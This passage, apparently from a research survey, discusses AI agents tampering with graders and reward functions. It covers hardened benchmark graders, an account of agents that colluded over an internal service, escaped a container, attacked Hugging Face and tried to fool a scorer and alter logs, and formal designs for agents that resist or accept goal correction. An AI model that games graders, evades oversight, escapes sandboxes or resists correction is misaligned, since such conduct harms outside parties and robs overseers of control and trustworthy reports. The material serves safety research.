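The team attacked its own graders during development and added a check for each attack that worked. In one task, agents had to speed up an encryption library. A program that stored its earlier outputs and returned them for repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, while the legitimate reference solution was 38 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed run.

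*Multi-step SWE* combines these tests with most of the isolation measures above. It grades a copy of the agent's work in a separate container, builds the program from source, and runs it under an account that cannot read the answers or write the score. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the agent gets no reward. The paper reports which early attacks succeeded but not how often attacks succeed against the finished graders, so we cannot compare their strength with SplitBench's.

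Some tasks have too many good solutions for any fixed set of tests to cover. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) gives agents vague requests of the kind that senior engineers receive, such as "make this faster". The grader is an AI model, GPT-6 Sol, which reads the agent's transcript, runs its code and marks it against a list of criteria. It treats test results as evidence and judges how much weight to give them.

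This grader runs in the agent's own container, the arrangement that SplitBench was designed to avoid. To compensate, Heiner and colleagues copy the marking criteria into the container only after the agent has finished, stop any programs it left running, and make the grader ignore instruction files left in the workspace. They also take the final marks directly from the grader's output and record signs of tampering, such as altered system software.

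An AI grader can notice that a file contains every number below ten million, which a simple test cannot. But the grader also reads text that the agent wrote, which gives the agent a way to mislead it. In a study with human engineers, three AI graders, not including GPT-6 Sol, agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. That is reassuring about ordinary work, but the study did not measure how well a grader resists deliberate deception.

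### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment gave them no direct internet access, but they could reach one internal service, Artifactory, which OpenAI provided for installing software packages.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the trouble began earlier. In May, agents were already using Artifactory to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Agents then found a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to escape their environment and get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

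OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents put much of their collective effort into several large projects to find a general-purpose way to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer or tamper with it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they developed a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Redwood Research found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

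Artifactory, the part that failed, delivered software and did not compute scores. It still belonged to the trusted base because two important claims depended on it: that the agents could not communicate, and that they could not reach the internet. Houlamy and colleagues report a second failure, in which agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain full control of the host machine.

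A separate grader would not have prevented the attack. SplitBench limits which sites an agent can reach but not what it does there, and Artifactory was a permitted destination. The escape from the container would also have defeated SplitBench's other boundaries. Houlamy and colleagues suggest inspecting individual requests as well as destinations, though this requires decrypting the agent's traffic inside a trusted component.

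Blocking the network would have removed only about 2% of the exposure in BenchShield's collection, because nearly all of the recorded cheating was local. But the incident shows that blocking the network matters more than this percentage suggests, since an agent that reaches it can harm people who have no connection with the benchmark.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It is unclear how much the outside investigators could learn about those signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the first use of the message board in May. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

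### From evaluation to training

All the success rates above come from tests of finished models. None of the researchers trained an agent on rewards from a protected grader. Zeng and colleagues came closest by repairing 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks for terminal agents. The repairs cut Opus 5's success rate without hints from 90.1% to 35.1%, but the team left the effect on training to future work.

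The Hugging Face incident also happened during an evaluation, but the model that drove it was trained in reinforcement-learning runs that OpenAI had begun in May and June.

Isolated graders may well be weaker in training. SplitBench sends its results only to the people running the benchmark, so the agent learns nothing from a failed attack. In training, the agent learns from the reward, which reveals whether an attack worked. If a chess task has one fixed answer and the agent meets it hundreds of times, it will eventually learn the right move from the rewards, even if the hidden data stays secret. Fresh inputs for each attempt prevent this memorizing, but many tasks have only one answer.

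Training also gives an agent more chances to return to a weak task. After repair, Opus 5's attacks without hints succeeded 12.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench. If every task had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 32% of them, but they did so on only 17.6%. On those tasks, about two attempts out of three succeeded, while on the rest every attempt failed. In training, an agent would repeatedly earn rewards by cheating on those few vulnerable tasks.

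Impossible tasks would be even worse, because only attempts that cheated could earn a reward. Designers can look for such tasks by checking that a known honest solution passes, as both SplitBench and the repair system by Zeng and colleagues do.

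## Can an agent be designed so that tampering gains it nothing?

Locks, voting computers and isolated graders block an agent from tampering but leave it with a reason to try, so a capable agent may keep testing a barrier until it finds a gap. Some researchers have instead tried to design agents that would gain nothing by tampering, even if no barrier stopped them.

Suppose the cleaning robot can rewrite its own decision-weighting component, which counts clean rooms. It could clean ten rooms, or it could replace the count with a rule that always returns 1,000, after which it would have no reason to clean. The new rule scores the second plan at 1,000, but the present rule scores it at 0 because no room gets cleaned. Whether the robot tampers depends on which rule it uses to compare the plans.

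### Judging a change by the present goal

Menezes's puzzle program, which gave itself an infinite score by changing its scoring rule, evaluated that change by the new rule. According to the *preservation argument*, an agent that evaluates possible futures by its current utility function will normally reject changes to that function.

Yampolskiy quotes several versions of the argument. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine that values winning games and keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could change itself to raise the count directly, but its model of the world predicts that the changed version would win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent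 the change.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) turned the argument into a proof. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the program that will make its next choice. It rates every combination by its present standards and switches programs only for a strict improvement. A switch would be worthwhile only if the new program at some point made a choice that the old program rates above its own. That is impossible because the old program always makes the choice it rates highest, so the agent keeps its program.

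### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The argument works only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three agent designs. A *policy* here is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow after a change | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
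|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | In favour | It cares only about surviving to enjoy a false score |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | Against harmful changes | It resists correction |

In the paper's main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a constant 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the most any plan could be worth. The hedonistic agent therefore exploits the bug. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change, and rejects the change because its current utility function favors winning.

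The ignorant agent also uses its present function, but it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now even if it changes itself. It therefore expects the change to make no difference, and may or may not make it. A robot like this might wreck its own circuits without expecting to clean any worse afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave its behaviour equally good by its original utility function, such as rewriting its code to run faster. But they note that the proof doesn't rule out input tampering, which leaves the utility function unchanged. The agent could still alter the chess program so that it reports false wins.

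### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs assume some of the protection that a designer might hope they make unnecessary. Hibbard's proof requires that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If the environment could write to the program, an intruder or a stray bit flip could change the utility function regardless of what the agent prefers.

If others can read an agent's program, they can reward the agent for changing it. Suppose a neighbour can inspect the robot's program and offers to clean 20 rooms if the robot adopts a rule that values idleness. The robot could clean only 10 rooms itself, so accepting scores higher under its present rule.

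The 2016 proof has similar limits. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, which they call reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. They also consider only changes that the agent makes, and assume that it knows what each change will do.

A realistic agent also defends whatever utility function it has now. If a memory fault makes the robot value dirty rooms, it has a reason to stop anyone from repairing the fault. Error-correcting memory and write protection therefore matter at least as much for this agent as for an ordinary one.

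### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The same idea can be applied to reinforcement learning. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call it *current-reward-function optimisation*. At time 1, an ordinary agent plans to maximize the rewards it will actually receive:

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

S₂ and S₃ are future states, and Θ₂ and Θ₃ are the reward function's parameters at those times. If the agent can raise the total by changing Θ₂, it has a reason to do so. The alternative is to score every future state with the parameters in use now:

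R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Changing Θ₂ no longer affects the total directly, and the agent can't change Θ₁ because that value is already in the past.

The paper's example is the small grid where a reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent meets its user. The parameters for rocks and diamonds are each either −1 or +1, and the reward is:

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

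The agent can flip a parameter by stepping on that parameter's square. If the agent meets the user, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 at each step, although the intended reward is 0.

An agent that scores the future with its current reward parameters never flips them. But if those parameters mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds, the agent may still avoid the user who would correct them. It can foresee that after a correction it would collect diamonds, which its current parameters count as a loss, so it preserves the mistake and gathers rocks. These are deductions about what an optimal agent would do, and the paper reports no training results for them.

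### Letting people correct the goal

One remedy is to make the agent plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It then has no incentive to avoid the user. If its route takes it past the user, the user corrects the reward function and the agent gathers diamonds as intended. This agent resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, which is also indifferent to change, and that indifference is useful when the change is a correction.

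The agent is also indifferent to changes caused by accidents or sabotage. Everitt and colleagues write that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function or to let the user change it. If the agent won't protect the function, someone else must, for example with signed updates and write protection. The proof also requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might alter it to convince them that it would cooperate.

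Such an agent can also contradict itself. It may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area, and then have to remove them after the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that plan for corrections:

- A *direct learning* agent treats what the user says as evidence of the intended reward function. It goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. But it may ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it the wrong assumptions about how users behave, and it could have a reason to interrogate people forcefully.
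- A *counterfactual* agent works out which reward function the user would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Manipulating the real user then gains it nothing, but it may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

Both can require a lot of computation.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proposes compensating the agent with extra reward when people change its utility function. In the paper's simulation, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, each petrol car is worth 2 points and each electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, people decide to change the value of a petrol car to −2. At any step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources lobbying to delay the decision.

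An agent that lobbies for one round gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points. If this delays the change by one step, the agent earns 20 points from petrol cars in that step instead of 10 from electric ones. An ordinary agent therefore lobbies, and if its influence is strong enough, the change never happens.

Holtman adds a balancing term at the moment of the change. If the agent could expect 200 more points under the old function but only 100 under the new one, the term gives it the missing 100. The agent then loses nothing from the change, and in the simulation it never lobbies, however much influence it has.

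This agent plans as if no change would ever come, so it neglects things it will need later. In one version of the simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. The agent skips the service, switches to electric cars when told to, and soon has to stop work altogether. Holtman corrects this with a penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars.

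People send their changes through an input terminal, which also needs physical protection. The proof that the agent is indifferent to who controls the terminal assumes that the terminal is shielded from the rest of the world. Holtman also lists the concern that an agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Protecting Θ does not stop the robot from taping a picture over its lens, because today's reward function would give the picture a high score. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen although he can't see them. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

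In one of his examples, an agent can see a switch that is either on or off, and earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also override its own view of the switch. With an accurate view, it can be sure of the answer three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it averages:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

If the agent overrides its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so accurate observations are worth more to it than false ones. But Hibbard shows this only for two small examples, and points out that an agent in a fully predictable world may eventually stop needing to observe it.

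Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. "90% sure the floor is clean" might be encoded as (0.9, 0.1) in one version of the agent's model and as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A locked reward function would then reward the opposite of what it did before. The designers have to keep the reward function matched to the model's encoding, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the floor is really clean.

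*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests a related design in which the agent uses rewards as evidence about the utility function it should pursue. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs limits its actions so that it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. With this constraint, the designers do not have to list the forbidden actions.

### Asking about one action while taking another

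Unlike the designs above, which all change how an agent plans, *decoupled approval* changes how it learns (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, and the agent learns to choose actions with high ratings. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

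Suppose the robot can sweep, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whichever rating arrives next. At first, the robot is equally likely to pick either action:

| Action taken | Action rated | Deserved rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Sweep | 1 | 1 |
| Sweep | Press the button | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button | Sweep | 1 | 11 |
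| Press the button | Press the button | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the action taken is always the action rated, so only the first and last rows occur. Pressing the button gets 10 and sweeping gets 1, so the robot learns to press the button. With decoupling, all four rows are equally common. Sweeping then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so sweeping leads by 1 point, as it would without tampering. The robot can still press the button, but training does not favour it.

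Uesato and colleagues prove that the average learning update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. The supervisor needs to know which actions are good in the long run, but doesn't need to recognize tampering. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. If pressing the button raised only the rating for pressing it, from 0 to 10, that rating would average 5 while the rating for sweeping stayed at 1. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, the robot would learn nothing.

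*REALab*, the simulated world used to test the method, has no secure reward channel. It stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the feedback only until the next rating arrives, but moving the other corrupts it permanently because the program that writes the ratings keeps measuring from where that block used to be.

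Agents trained with ordinary learning methods tampered. Agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their tasks well, even though the ratings contained no penalty for it. But the ratings came from a program that knew which actions were best, so the experiment did not test whether people could rate actions as accurately.

Decoupled approval can tolerate some corruption of the ratings, but the learning program still needs protection. If the agent could control which action the supervisor rates, it could ask for a rating of pressing the button whenever it pressed it. The rated action would then match the action taken, as in ordinary training. The agent could also bypass the ratings by rewriting the learning program.

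### A room whose door ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced the Boxed Myopic AI that Cohen described on the podcast. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and optimizes only for the current episode's rewards. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

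The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to open the door to leave. Opening the door ends the episode, and by then the agent has received every reward it cares about. Even if it knew how to take over the world, doing so would not raise its reward.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), when someone presses the button to open the door, it opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step in the episode. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, the agent loses up to 40 points, so it also has a reason not to drive the operator out.

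Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. Their safety result also holds only in the limit, after enough learning, and depends on another assumption about how the agent models the world. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

This design relies heavily on physical protection. If a signal can get through the wall during an episode, the agent can affect the outside world while it is still collecting rewards, and the argument fails. The room also doesn't protect the operator's judgement, so even though the agent has no reason to seek power outside, it may still earn a high reward by persuading the operator that a bad answer is good.

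### Limiting what false data can earn

A designer who can't remove the incentive to tamper can try to make it smaller. Holtman does this by capping the reward that any sensor can produce. In his car factory, the reward for production is:

min(C, estimated number of cars built)

The cap, C, is twice the output the designers expect over the next few months. If they expect 10 cars per step, C is 20, so faking a billion cars earns the agent no more reward than faking 20. With a γ of 0.99, a reward of 20 at every step has a discounted total of 20/(1 − 0.99), or 2,000. A penalty slightly above 2,000 for breaking into the computer would therefore outweigh anything the agent could gain from false production figures. Without the cap, the agent could outweigh any fixed penalty by faking enough cars.

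Holtman warns against making the penalty enormous. A capable agent might then stop building cars and devote all its resources to guarding the computer against earthquakes and burglars. It could also endanger people who did not intend to break in.

The penalty works only if something detects the break-in. Holtman puts the computer in a separate building, with sensors watching five metres of mostly empty space around it. Encryption protects the data from the factory, and the sensor that counts the cars has its own guarded zone.

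He also suggests a decoy button in the factory, guarded by the same kind of sensors. Pressing the button without setting off the sensors earns the agent a high reward and shuts it down. An agent that found a way past the sensors would then do best to press the button first.

The agent could still stage a false scene in front of the sensor that counts the cars. The cap limits the reward gained this way but does not eliminate it. Holtman relies on people to notice such tricks and fix the reward function through the input terminal. The penalty deters only an agent that correctly predicts it will get caught.

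### Is one wrong decision inevitable?

Yampolskiy doubts that agents can predict the effects of changing themselves well enough for the preservation argument to work. He supposes that an agent judges such changes with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman. On average, one decision in 100 would then be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

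If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision grows with the number of decisions, as it did with repeated attempts to fool the robot's sensors:

| Decisions about changing itself | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | Practically certain | Practically certain |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. The 1% chance of error applies only to decisions about self-modification, but the trillions include decisions of every kind, such as where to put a foot. An agent that considered ten changes to itself in its lifetime would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong.

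An agent can make a wrong decision that is still safe, such as rejecting a harmless improvement. If it changes itself only when it is nearly certain of the result, most of its errors will be mistaken rejections like this. The Gödel machine goes further by requiring a proof, so its error rate depends on whether its assumptions, proof checker and hardware are sound.

Yampolskiy is right that the agent needs to know what a change will do. He compares the agent to someone who finds an unlabelled pill and has to work out its effects before taking it. The 2016 proof assumes that the agent already knows this, and Everitt and colleagues list relaxing the assumption as an important next step. Until then, write protection can reduce the number of decisions that matter. If the agent can change its utility function only through an update that two people have signed, its own misjudgement is not enough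 to cause a disaster.

### Do trained agents value reward at all?

Most of these designs assume that an agent compares possible futures using a reward or utility function. Turner challenges that assumption, arguing that trained agents generally do not pursue reward and that training may produce only a collection of habits.

If he is right, a trained robot might leave its reward function alone even without a special design. But replacing Θ₂ with Θ₁ in a formula wouldn't be enough to make a robot safe, because the trained network might not calculate anything like that formula. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues set aside the separate problem of a trained model that develops its own goals.

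Decoupled approval is less vulnerable to the objection because Uesato and colleagues' proof concerns the direction in which each update pushes behaviour on average, and it holds whether or not the agent cares about its ratings. Turner's own description of training gives a reason to use decoupled approval, since a robot that receives high ratings after tampering may learn to tamper without ever having wanted a high rating.

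Recent models sometimes plan around their graders. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, which is hard to explain as a simple reflex. They must have had some representation of the scorer and of what it would accept.

The agents' cheating doesn't show that they valued reward. The incident happened during an evaluation, so a high score would not have led to a learning update. The agents may have pursued the score for its own sake, or they may have learned in training to get tasks accepted by any available means. Impossible tasks prompted most of the first attempts to cheat, which suggests that many agents turned to cheating only when honest work could not succeed.

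Experiments by Zhong and colleagues in 2025 are also evidence against a single explanation for all models. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks, which would be surprising if passing the tests were its only goal. They were much less effective on o3.
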